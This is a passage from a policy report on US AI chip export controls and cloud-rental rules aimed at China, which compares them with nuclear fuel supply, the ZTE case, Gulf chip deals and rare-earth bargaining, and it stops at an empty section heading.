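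The size of the final training run can't fully explain why Chinese models trail the best American ones. Developers also need computing power to test new designs and data, and many of these experiments fail. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think the final run may account for a fifth or less of the total computing power used. Kaplan, who credits better methods with most of the recent growth in ability, still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company with more chips can run more experiments, so it is more likely to find the next improvement first.

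Efficiency gains also multiply the computing capacity a developer already has. If a new method makes every chip six times as useful, a company with 25 times as many chips as its rival still has 25 times the capacity. It can train a larger model or run 25 times as many copies of the same one. Epoch AI similarly argues that methods that let Huawei use less high-bandwidth memory would ease Nvidia's shortage too.

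How much efficiency gains help China therefore depends on what the United States is trying to prevent. If it wants to stop Chinese developers from building AI with a dangerous ability at all, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, chip controls lose force quickly, because the computing power needed keeps falling. If it wants to stay ahead, or to keep China from running AI on the same scale, the controls lose much less force.

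Yan Junjie, the founder of the Chinese company MiniMax, said in December 2026 that redesigning the company's system had made its new model, M4, 55 times as efficient as two months earlier. He still gave the model only 50 points out of 100, and blamed the shortage of computing power.

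## Is control of cloud computing a stronger or a weaker lever?

A developer that cannot buy enough chips can rent them. It sends its code and data to a data centre in another country, runs the job there, and downloads the result. The difference between renting and buying may be small for the developer, but it matters to a government that wants to control access.

Suppose two Chinese companies each use 10,000 Nvidia chips. One bought them, and the other rents them in Malaysia. If Washington cuts both off, the first can keep using its chips but can't buy more, while the second loses access to all 10,000 the same day. Control over rented chips should therefore keep its force longer than control over sales. Lutnick's plan to get China "addicted" to American chips would make more sense if China rented them.

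A careful customer keeps copies of its data at home, divides its work among several providers, and does not rent computing for anything that can't be interrupted. Once a company has downloaded a trained model, it can run the model on Chinese chips, which already do much of China's inference. Closing the company's account will not get the model back, so the threat to close it is strongest before a training run finishes.

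### Why the original controls missed renting

US rules already barred Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries from freely buying advanced chips, as Liu (2026) notes in *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* But a Singaporean or Malaysian company could buy the same chips and rent them to those Chinese companies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models this way in South-East Asia, according to Hwang (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. Data centres multiplied in Malaysia, which had cheap land and power. Chinese firms now dominate the region's rental market, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

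Export controls mainly cover goods that cross borders, and a chip in Malaysia doesn't cross one when someone in Hangzhou uses it remotely. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, advised that supplying computing capacity through the cloud fell outside its rules. It repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a note by the law firm Wiley. Hardly anyone was then thinking about companies renting thousands of chips to train a language model.

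The House of Representatives has twice voted to close the gap, passing one version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024 and another on 12 January 2026, the second by 369 votes to 22. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the bill would let the government extend existing export controls to remote use of American technology if that use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee the next day, and PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it there in August. It will lapse unless the Senate passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

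### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it is to find out what happens to chips abroad. It reportedly agreed to $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). In a joint statement, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) described an investigation that began in 2024. Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company's premises. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation.

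Megaspeed in effect denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with the inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore's police found no offence, though investigations continue, The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports. A census can show whether the chips are still in the building, but not who has been using them. Even if a Chinese company was renting them, that was generally legal until November 2026.

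### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, without waiting for the Senate, the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access that took effect three days later. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), regulates renting indirectly, by attaching a condition to the chips. Anyone who exports them, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre supplying "significant volumes" of computing to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

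The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts serving such customers later, its operator needs a licence. An operator that was already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Operators must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, are exempt.

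"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For one chip, the measure is roughly

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per number}$$

An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is therefore around 760 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, they would need about a year to train a model like Meituan's LongCat, whose training took 10²⁵ operations. Garcia Herrero calls the threshold low and thinks it covers almost any AI data centre.

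The limit applies to a single site or to "linked" sites that share work. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres. That would do little for training a large model, but it could work well for inference, where each question is a separate job.

The US government now requires a licence for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will pass them on. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if certain reports are filed. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage in South-East Asia, and if they take business from local operators, the US government will find it easier to learn who is using the chips. The government has also threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion, much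 as it uses secondary sanctions against foreign banks.

The rule affected lenders within days. Four loans worth $7.8 billion for data centres serving Chinese companies were delayed or lacked lenders, though nobody reported a cancellation, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026). *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia had attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of the year, and that projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk.

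Operators can still get around the rule. Because it works through exports, it seems not to cover data centres inside the United States, which the Remote Access Security Act could reach. It provides no leverage over a foreign data centre filled with Huawei chips. An operator that already has all the American chips it wants may not much fear losing future ones, although it would also risk legal penalties. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about past rentals "contestable", so operators may challenge them.

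Enforcement is also in doubt, because the Commerce Department has to enforce a rule it may not support. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's announcement, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. CNN's sources said that Commerce had resisted new restrictions while Bessent, Rubio and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, pushed for them, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*.

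Officials will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule is not quite a ban. They could deny access to every Chinese customer, or they could grant it on conditions, such as a report on every large training run, and withdraw it if the customer broke the conditions.

### What can a provider see?

A cloud provider knows which account rented which chips, when, and who paid. It can measure how much power the chips draw and how much data passes between them. Training tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks with heavy traffic among them, while the load from inference rises and falls with the number of users. The provider can usually tell the two apart without reading the customer's data, though a customer could make this harder by disguising a training run.

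It can also calculate the largest model that a customer could have trained. If someone rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days, those chips can do at most

$$10^4 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 2.6 \times 10^6 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{25}$$

operations on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on 8-bit ones. This would be useful for verifying a limit on training. It would not show what the model was for or whether it was dangerous, and the customer could have done another part of the training elsewhere.

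None of this helps much if the provider doesn't know who the customer is. A Chinese developer could rent through a new company in Singapore, and the bill would show only that company's name. Banks have long had to identify the people behind an account under "know your customer" rules. If cloud companies had to do the same, they could trace the Singaporean company to its owner and add up what one developer had rented under several names. Someone, presumably a government, would have to collect the companies' records to add up rentals from different providers.

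The November rule takes a step towards this by making operators investigate ownership. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). One of its sponsors said it would give companies the "legal clarity" to do so. Voluntary reporting is a modest start, because providers may lose the customers they report.

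### Europe prepares for a cut-off that has not come

The United States has not cut Europe off from cloud computing, but Europeans have started to prepare for that possibility. They depend on American providers even more than the rest of the world does. Synergy Research Group found in July 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 per cent of the European market and European companies about 15 per cent. If the three American companies left, the remaining providers would have to more than triple their capacity to replace them.

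A *sovereign cloud* is one whose owners, staff and data centres are subject to local law, so that the American government can't order it to close an account or hand over data. Fishman reports that European governments are funding sovereign clouds, along with hardware and software to go with them, and replacing American programs in sensitive agencies. American companies also offer "sovereign" versions of their services with European staff. These give customers more control, but the parent company is still subject to American law.

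In February 2025 the Trump administration imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, and he later lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not suspended its services to the court. Whatever the cause, European officials could see that sanctions on one person might disrupt the computer services of a whole institution.

The other warning came in January 2025, when the Biden administration announced limits on how much computing power could be exported, as chips, to most of the world, including some EU members. It never enforced the limits, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed them. Still, Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, thinks the attempt showed other governments that Washington was willing and able to control their access to computing power. She notes that even close allies have called for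 computing that does not come from the United States.

So far, European customers have moved little of their computing away from American cloud providers. European providers' share of their home market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to about 15 per cent in 2022, and was about the same in 2025. Because the market was growing fast, European providers were still gaining customers, but no faster than the Americans. Moving is expensive because a company that has built its programs around Amazon's services has to rewrite and test them before it can leave. In return, it gets only protection against something that may never happen. European businesses have the same reason to stay that banks have to keep using dollars.

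A sovereign cloud also leaves Europe dependent on American chips, because European AI data centres will probably use Nvidia's. Washington could no longer close a cloud account at once, but it could still block sales of the next generation of chips.

Egan recommends that the United States keep the most advanced training at home and among its closest allies, and supply partners generously with somewhat less computing power. She also recommends technical methods that protect customers' privacy. The provider can still count the chips and hours customers use without reading any of their data.

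### Cloud on the three dates

| | First workaround | Workaround at scale | Loss of leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, rented American chips | 2026 for training large models, with LongCat | Not reached | Unknown; nobody has yet offered access in return for a concession |
| Europe, American cloud services | Before 2017, with European providers | Not reached; market share flat from 2022 to 2025 | Unknown; no general cut-off has been threatened |

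American companies' market share makes Washington's position towards Europe look strong, but a full cut-off would fail Fishman's test of asymmetric harm. Those companies would lose one of their largest markets, and every other customer would have a reason to leave. A threat against a single official or agency is more believable, but European governments are moving these users off American services first. Officials and agencies may therefore escape the most likely threat long before most European businesses have moved anything.

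The lever over China was probably strongest just before the rule. China's leading developers were training their best models on rented American chips, though Washington had no clear legal power to cut them off. It now has that power over most data centres abroad, but the developers have until February to finish training runs, download their models and look for other chips. As they do, continued access becomes a little less valuable to them each month.

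## Has control of a vital supply ever secured safety commitments?

For about twenty years, the United States was almost the only supplier of fuel for most of the non-communist world's nuclear reactors. It made buyers promise not to use the fuel for weapons and to let inspectors check. Many of those promises outlasted the American monopoly, so this is the closest precedent for trading chips for AI safety commitments.

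Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 2 to 3 per cent, and a bomb needs more than 90. Enrichment plants raise the concentration. The US government had three, built for its own weapons programme. In early 1975 GAO, the auditor of the US Congress, noted that no other country sold enrichment abroad on a large scale. It expected enriched uranium to fuel more than 90 per cent of the world's power reactors during that decade.

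A typical large reactor also has to replace a third of its fuel every 18 months, according to *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery* (Montange, 1986). A country that lost its supplier would soon have to shut down power stations it had already paid for. Selling reactor fuel was therefore more like renting out computing power or servicing lithography machines than like selling a chip, which runs for years after delivery.

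### Fuel in return for inspections

President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, announced in December 1953, offered other countries help with nuclear energy if they gave up nuclear weapons. Under US law, a buyer's government had to sign an agreement for cooperation before it received any fuel. In an early agreement, published in the United Nations treaty series, Israel promised to maintain *safeguards* on the enriched uranium it leased. Safeguards are the records, measurements and inspections that account for nuclear material, so that nobody can divert it to a weapon unnoticed. Within a few years the United States had 32 agreements for research and seven for nuclear power. Early agreements also required buyers to send their used fuel to plants that the US government ran or approved, because used fuel contains plutonium, another bomb material.

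Supplying nuclear fuel gave the United States influence even over reactors it had not sold. The State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, from the 1970s, explains that a country with a non-American reactor still had to accept American safeguards if it wanted American fuel.

But some reactors run on natural uranium, so their owners did not need American enrichment. Israel made plutonium for its weapons in one that France had supplied, so it could keep its promise about American fuel and still build a bomb.

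India also took this route. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) describes how India encouraged American, Soviet, British, Canadian and French suppliers to bid against one another. Canada sold it a research reactor, the United States provided heavy water to run the reactor, and an American company helped design the plant that extracted the plutonium. India refused to let international inspectors into these facilities, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device. The American monopoly covered only enrichment, which India did not need because its device used plutonium.

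### The order books close

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American plants, began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before the first delivery. The oil crisis then made nuclear power more attractive. By the end of June 1974, contracts and pending requests covered reactors totaling 364,000 megawatts, but the three plants could supply only about 320,000 even when stretched. The Commission stopped signing contracts. In August it gave firm contracts to 33 of the 78 waiting foreign requests. The other 45 got conditional contracts, which would take effect only if American regulators approved the reuse of plutonium as fuel, but President Nixon promised these customers that they would get their fuel anyway. The Commission took no more long-term orders.

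During the freeze, the Commission made an exception for Egypt, Israel and Iran because Nixon had promised them fuel. The exception broke with its policy of serving customers in order, which American officials had considered a major asset in nuclear diplomacy. In *Future Uranium Enrichment in the U.S.*, a National Security Council staff memo, David Elliott called the affair a "debacle".

The timing suggests that other governments were already planning their own enrichment plants when the United States closed its order books, although Montange argues that the closure forced them to build. In March 1974, the Commission's office in Brussels reported that Europeans had little interest in American contracts, partly because two European groups were planning plants: Eurodif, led by France, and Urenco, owned by Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany. The Soviet Union was also offering enrichment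 to Western Europe and Japan at slightly lower prices. Europeans still sent a rush of requests to Washington just before the June deadline, and GAO thought doubts about the European projects might be one cause. The United States turned some of these requests away, giving up customers it might have kept.

GAO warned that the United States could lose its influence over other countries' nuclear policies along with its dominance of the market. A memo in the Ford Library argued that uncertainty about American enrichment policy was already reducing the opportunities to apply safeguards.

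Congress then asked buyers for more just as they were gaining alternatives. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 required countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities before they could import American fuel. In a letter to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the Department of Energy (1979) reported that West German utilities had cancelled contracts for two reactors, would soon cancel two more, and were moving to European suppliers. The utility behind one of the reactors, Philippsburg-2, worried that the new law would delay its export licence, though it had no complaint about the fuel's quality or the production schedule. NRC staff found that Europeans saw American requirements as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive". West Germany had already accepted international inspections, so the United States was losing these customers over reliability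 more than over inspections.

The American share of the world enrichment market had fallen to 47 per cent by the time Bodde (1985) testified to Congress for its budget office. The United States charged $135 for a standard unit of enrichment, compared with $115 at Eurodif and about $90 at Urenco. Nuclear power had also grown much more slowly than expected, and surplus stocks of enriched uranium could have met world demand for more than a year and a half. In the simple price formula, with s at 5, a cut-off raises the price by 111 per cent when the controlled share is 95 per cent, and by 17 per cent when it is 47 per cent.

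### Why the inspections outlasted the monopoly

By then, inspections no longer depended on the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, had taken over much of the inspection work from individual suppliers. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the agency inspect their nuclear material. In return, they would get help with civilian nuclear power. A West German utility could switch from American to European fuel, but its government had still signed the treaty.

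The new suppliers could have undermined this arrangement by selling on easier terms, and some had begun to. West Germany agreed to sell Brazil plants for making nuclear fuel, and France agreed to sell one to Pakistan. In *A Market-Sharing Approach to the World Nuclear Sales Problem*, Ribicoff called these sales the first sharp break by major industrial nations with American policy. A country with its own enrichment plant would no longer need to accept conditions in return for fuel, and a country with a reprocessing plant could extract plutonium for bombs from used fuel.

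In his *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, President Ford (1976) recalled his concern that suppliers were relaxing their conditions to win sales. At American initiative, the main suppliers met in London in April 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In January 1976 they adopted common rules under which members would avoid selling enrichment and reprocessing plants to countries that had none, and the IAEA would inspect any they did sell. France and West Germany had resisted joining, and Gheorghe credits pressure from the United States and the Soviet Union with bringing them in. The two cooperated on this throughout the rest of the Cold War because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

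South Korea had become less sure of American protection and was trying to buy heavy-water reactors from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to withhold funding for the reactors it had already sold to South Korea and to end all nuclear trade. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors. France was willing to withdraw its offer if it received compensation. South Korea began to back down in January 1976, and the reprocessing deal fell through that year. South Korean scientists went on to experiment with enrichment in a laboratory that no inspectors visited, but it could not make enough material for a bomb, and by 1981 the government had given up.

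By Gheorghe's count, seven countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, and only two between 1975 and 1990. North Korea has acquired them since, and South Africa has given its weapons up. Gheorghe attributes the slowdown mainly to the suppliers' cartel. The timing fits, but more countries were joining the treaty over the same years, and ten cases are too few to separate the two effects. The cartel also failed to block some routes to a bomb. Pakistan lost its French plant but built a bomb with centrifuge designs that one of its engineers, A. Q. Khan, had taken from a Urenco contractor in the Netherlands. Urenco's plants had given Europe independence from American fuel, but they also created another place from which the technology could be stolen.

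Cleary is more sceptical. His *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reviews American efforts in the 1970s to dissuade Iran, Brazil, South Korea and Pakistan, and concludes that optimism about such efforts is misplaced. Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) offers a way to reconcile the failures with the slowdown. Using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, it finds that the threat of American sanctions discouraged countries from starting weapons programmes but did not stop programmes already under way. Governments that relied heavily on American trade or protection knew what they would lose, so they did not start. Those that went ahead relied less on the United States, and sanctions on them usually failed. Counting only the sanctions that were imposed therefore misses most of the successes.

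The threat Miller describes became credible only in the late 1970s, when the United States was losing its dominance in enrichment. This suggests that broad dependence on the United States, including for military protection, could replace a monopoly on one input as a source of leverage. But that dependence can weaken too. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue that American nonproliferation policy is becoming less effective because of a less favourable balance of power, political division at home and declining legitimacy abroad.

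The commitments that lasted were those that other governments also wanted and an outside body could check. Israel's safeguards are a narrow example. *A List of Bilateral Civilian Interstate Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* records that in 1977 the United States and Israel continued the safeguards from an earlier agreement. Conditions that mainly Washington wanted were less successful. The 1978 act required the president to renegotiate older agreements to gain more say over what buyers did with used American fuel, and the European Community resisted until the mid-1990s.

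Washington could still win new commitments long after it had lost its monopoly. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave up any right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory in return for nuclear cooperation with the United States. The UAE then bought its reactors from South Korea.

### ZTE

The American action against the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE produced a much faster result. In 2017 ZTE pleaded guilty to illegally shipping American technology to Iran, agreed to pay up to $1.19 billion and promised to discipline the employees involved. In April 2018 the Commerce Department found that ZTE had lied about the discipline and paid most of those employees their bonuses. The department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years. ZTE used American chips and software throughout its products, and just over three weeks after the ban it announced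 that its main operations had stopped.

In June, after Xi Jinping appealed to Trump, ZTE accepted a new settlement. It paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, and agreed to replace its board and senior managers. The Commerce Department would also choose a team of compliance officers to work inside the company for ten years, at ZTE's expense, and answer to the department. The department lifted the ban in July but could reimpose it if ZTE broke the terms.

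ZTE was an easier target than a government because it was a single company facing collapse, and its managers could meet the American demands without giving up a national policy. Relief also came within weeks of the settlement. Miller, writing for CNAS, lists prompt and meaningful relief among several steps that would help keep sanctions useful in nuclear disputes. The monitors could read ZTE's documents and question its staff, so Washington did not have to rely on the company's word again.

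But the Chinese government saw how quickly the United States could close down one of China's largest technology companies. In May 2018, Xi told a meeting of scientists that China could not get core technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. Huawei reportedly built up stocks of American parts before its own cut-off in 2019. The push for self-reliance had begun before the ZTE case. China set up a state fund for its chip industry in 2014, and Egan puts the fund's total at close to $100 billion. Washington got a compliance team inside ZTE, but it also strengthened the case for replacing American chips throughout China.

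### G42 and the Gulf

G42 is an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. It needed American chips to build large models, but it used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. American officials feared it might pass technology to China. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Its investment arm then sold its Chinese holdings.

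In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also signed an assurance agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments, on security and the responsible use of AI. G42 had incentives besides chips, since it also received money and a powerful partner, and the UAE relies on the United States for defence. But G42, a state-linked company, had given up Chinese suppliers largely to keep access to American technology.

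The Biden administration tried to turn such bargains into a general system. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let 18 close allies and partners buy advanced chips with few limits and kept the ban on exports to China and other adversaries. Most other countries would each get roughly 50,000 H100-class chips through 2027, and a government could double its allowance by signing a security agreement with Washington. Companies could also qualify for much larger quantities if they protected their data centres against intruders, screened their staff and reduced their reliance on Chinese suppliers. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need in order to copy the model.

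In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Most of its requirements were due to apply two days later. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The Atomic Energy Commission had tried to avoid that problem with uranium by offering all its customers the same terms. The system never operated, so nobody can say how many governments would have signed security agreements.

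The administration preferred to negotiate country by country. That same month, it announced plans with the UAE for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also agreed to invest in data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. The deals with Saudi Arabia included more than $80 billion of investment by companies in both countries. When Egan reviewed the deals in July, the governments were still working out the security measures.

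In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the first large sales to G42 and to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, about 7 per cent of the yearly number in the UAE plan. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the announcement did not list. Selling chips in instalments lets Washington withhold later shipments if a buyer breaks its promises. Washington loses that leverage once the buyer has enough chips or another supplier.

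These agreements were mostly about security, which means keeping chips and models away from thieves, smugglers and China. Safety is about the harm a developer's own models might cause. A developer can post armed guards at its data centre, vet its staff and encrypt its model weights, and still train a model that helps an amateur make a biological weapon. The assurance agreement between Microsoft and G42 mentions responsible AI, but that is much vaguer than a promise to remove Huawei equipment. None of the terms announced in 2025 required a Gulf developer to submit a model for outside testing before release, report dangerous incidents or limit the size of a training run.

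### Who complied, and with what

| Target | What it needed | What it agreed to | How others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers of American reactor fuel, from the 1950s | Regular supplies of enriched uranium | Peaceful use and inspections | Inspectors measured the material |
| South Korea, 1976 | Reactors, finance and nuclear trade | No French reprocessing plant | France would know whether it had sold one |
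| ZTE, 2018 | American chips and software | A fine, new managers and a compliance team | Monitors worked inside the company |
| G42, 2023–2024 | American chips and a partner | To drop Chinese hardware and investments | Equipment and shareholdings leave evidence |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Large numbers of American chips | Protection against diversion | Reports to the US government, with few public details |

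Every target in the table was a dependent partner or a single company. Iran is the main exception among the cases so far. It accepted limits on its nuclear programme, with inspections, in 2015, when it was also under heavy pressure from its oil customers. China as a country is closer to the governments in Miller's study that pursued weapons programmes despite the threat of sanctions. It already has an AI industry and is working to depend less on the United States.

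The demands were also limited. Buyers of reactor fuel could still generate electricity, ZTE could still sell phones, and G42 could still build AI. France and West Germany accepted the American condition on their Symphonie satellites because it left them free to learn how to build and run such satellites. A cap on training large models would be a bigger demand on a country that sees AI as vital to its economy and army, because it would limit what the country wants the chips for.

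Judged by the number of suppliers, control of chips should give more leverage than control of nuclear goods. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) counts 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the civilian goods with nuclear uses that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. But nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, which physically distinguishes reactor fuel from bomb material. Inspectors could similarly count chips and estimate the computing power behind a training run, but they have no comparable way to measure whether the resulting model is safe.

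## What has the chip lever obtained from China so far?

China can withhold rare earths from the United States, whereas buyers of American reactor fuel had nothing comparable to withhold. China used this leverage twice in 2025. Since then Washington has loosened its chip controls on China several times, mostly in return for minerals or money. It has also begun talks with Beijing about the dangers of AI, but it is unclear whether chips had anything to do with them.

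### Rare earths against chips

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths and for magnets made with them. Officials issued the licences slowly, and carmakers ran short of supplies within weeks. In May, Ford stopped work at a Chicago factory for several days. Later in April, the US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, the weakened chip designed for Chinese buyers.

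The two governments cut their tariffs in Geneva in May, and American officials expected shipments of the magnets to resume. When few arrived, Washington told the companies that make chip-design software to stop selling it to China. In London in June, China agreed to speed up its licences, and in early July the United States let the software companies resume sales. Washington had made a specific demand and restored supply within about six weeks of cutting it off, but it regained only the minerals that American factories had been buying in March.

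In July, the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences for the H20 after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the sales were part of the agreement on magnets.

The second round began on 29 September, when the Commerce Department extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Until then, blacklisted firms could buy through subsidiaries. On 9 October China announced controls on five more rare earths and, from December, on many goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, even if the rare earths made up only 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. The controls on foreign-made goods resembled the American rule on chips made abroad with American tools. Trump then threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff and new limits on software.

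Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and China suspended the October controls for a year. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year and lowered some tariffs. The licences China had introduced in April stayed in force.

China had therefore got the United States to suspend an export control by threatening a measure it had announced only three weeks before. Paul Triolo, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026), describes the Busan agreement as a pledge to avoid major escalations, especially over chips and minerals. From then on, any new chip control carried a risk for American factories. But China did not get the United States to lift its bans on the best AI chips, high-bandwidth memory or EUV machines. Its hold on rare earths seems to have done more to discourage new American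 controls than to remove existing ones.

### Chips for a share of the revenue

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from chips licensed for sale in China. The Chinese government had already summoned Nvidia to ask whether its H20 chip could be secretly tracked or shut down, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and most of the sales covered by the agreement did not happen.

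On 8 December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200 if the US government received 25 per cent. An H200 scores about 15,800 on total processing performance, the measure used in the November 2026 rule on rented chips, and an H20 scores about 2,400. The Commerce Department's conditions, published in January 2026, required testing in the United States, limited the number of chips sold to China relative to American sales, and barred military use. They did not require buyers to test their AI models for dangerous abilities or report accidents. Washington also did not publicly ask the Chinese government for anything in return.

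Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that by May, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or up to about 750,000 in total. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the full quantity would have nearly equalled Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026 and added more than a quarter to ChinaTalk's estimate of all the computing power available to China. In July an American trade official said that very few had shipped, and Stan reports that Chinese customs was still blocking them in September.

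### What a refusal means for leverage

China's leading AI companies want Nvidia's H200 chips. In DigiChina, Lizzi Lee explains that the Chinese government has been divided, with some officials eager to relieve the shortage of computing power and others worried that American chips would delay the development of China's own. Aidan Powers-Riggs adds that buying Nvidia's chips means depending on Taiwan, where TSMC makes them.

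The bargaining condition from Clayton and colleagues' model has to change when a government makes the choice for its companies. Let D be the cost that the government assigns to becoming more dependent. It accepts an offer only if

$$V_{\text{access}} - D - T \ge V_{\text{cut off}}$$

where T is again the cost of meeting the American demand. Suppose H200s would raise Chinese companies' profits by $10 billion, but the government would give up $12 billion to avoid relying on them. It will then refuse the chips even if Washington asks for nothing, so an offer of H200s can't buy a safety commitment.

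China may still need foreign chips, even though it has refused H200s. Until November 2026, its developers could rent better Nvidia chips in Malaysia, which made H200s at home less valuable. China may also have been holding out for newer models. Huawei still uses foreign high-bandwidth memory, and Chinese factories still pay ASML to service their machines. An offer of more memory or a threat to stop servicing could therefore influence China, although an offer of H200s does not.

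The refusal suits an American policy of denying China chips, at least in the short run, because China ends up with fewer of them even without a ban. But like a ban, it also sends customers to Huawei.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200 while China built its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The limits on renting chips now provide a rough test of why orders were low. If orders rise as Chinese companies lose rented chips, the rentals probably made the H200 easy to refuse. If orders stay low, the Chinese government probably prefers a shortage of chips to dependence on American ones.

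### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi held their first summit of 2026 in Beijing in mid-May. Shortly before, Anthropic had given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model that is very capable at cyberattack and defence. Chinese officials at first suspected hype, or an excuse for more restrictions. Lee writes in DigiChina that they came to worry that American companies would have powerful tools for attacking Chinese networks while China had no access to them. That gave Beijing its own reason to discuss misuse and crisis communication.

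The two leaders discussed AI safety but signed nothing on it, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House also said that China would address American concerns about mineral shortages, and named yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. The two governments agreed to set up boards for trade and investment. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two official accounts and concludes that Washington promoted the deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine.

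### Washington, September 2026

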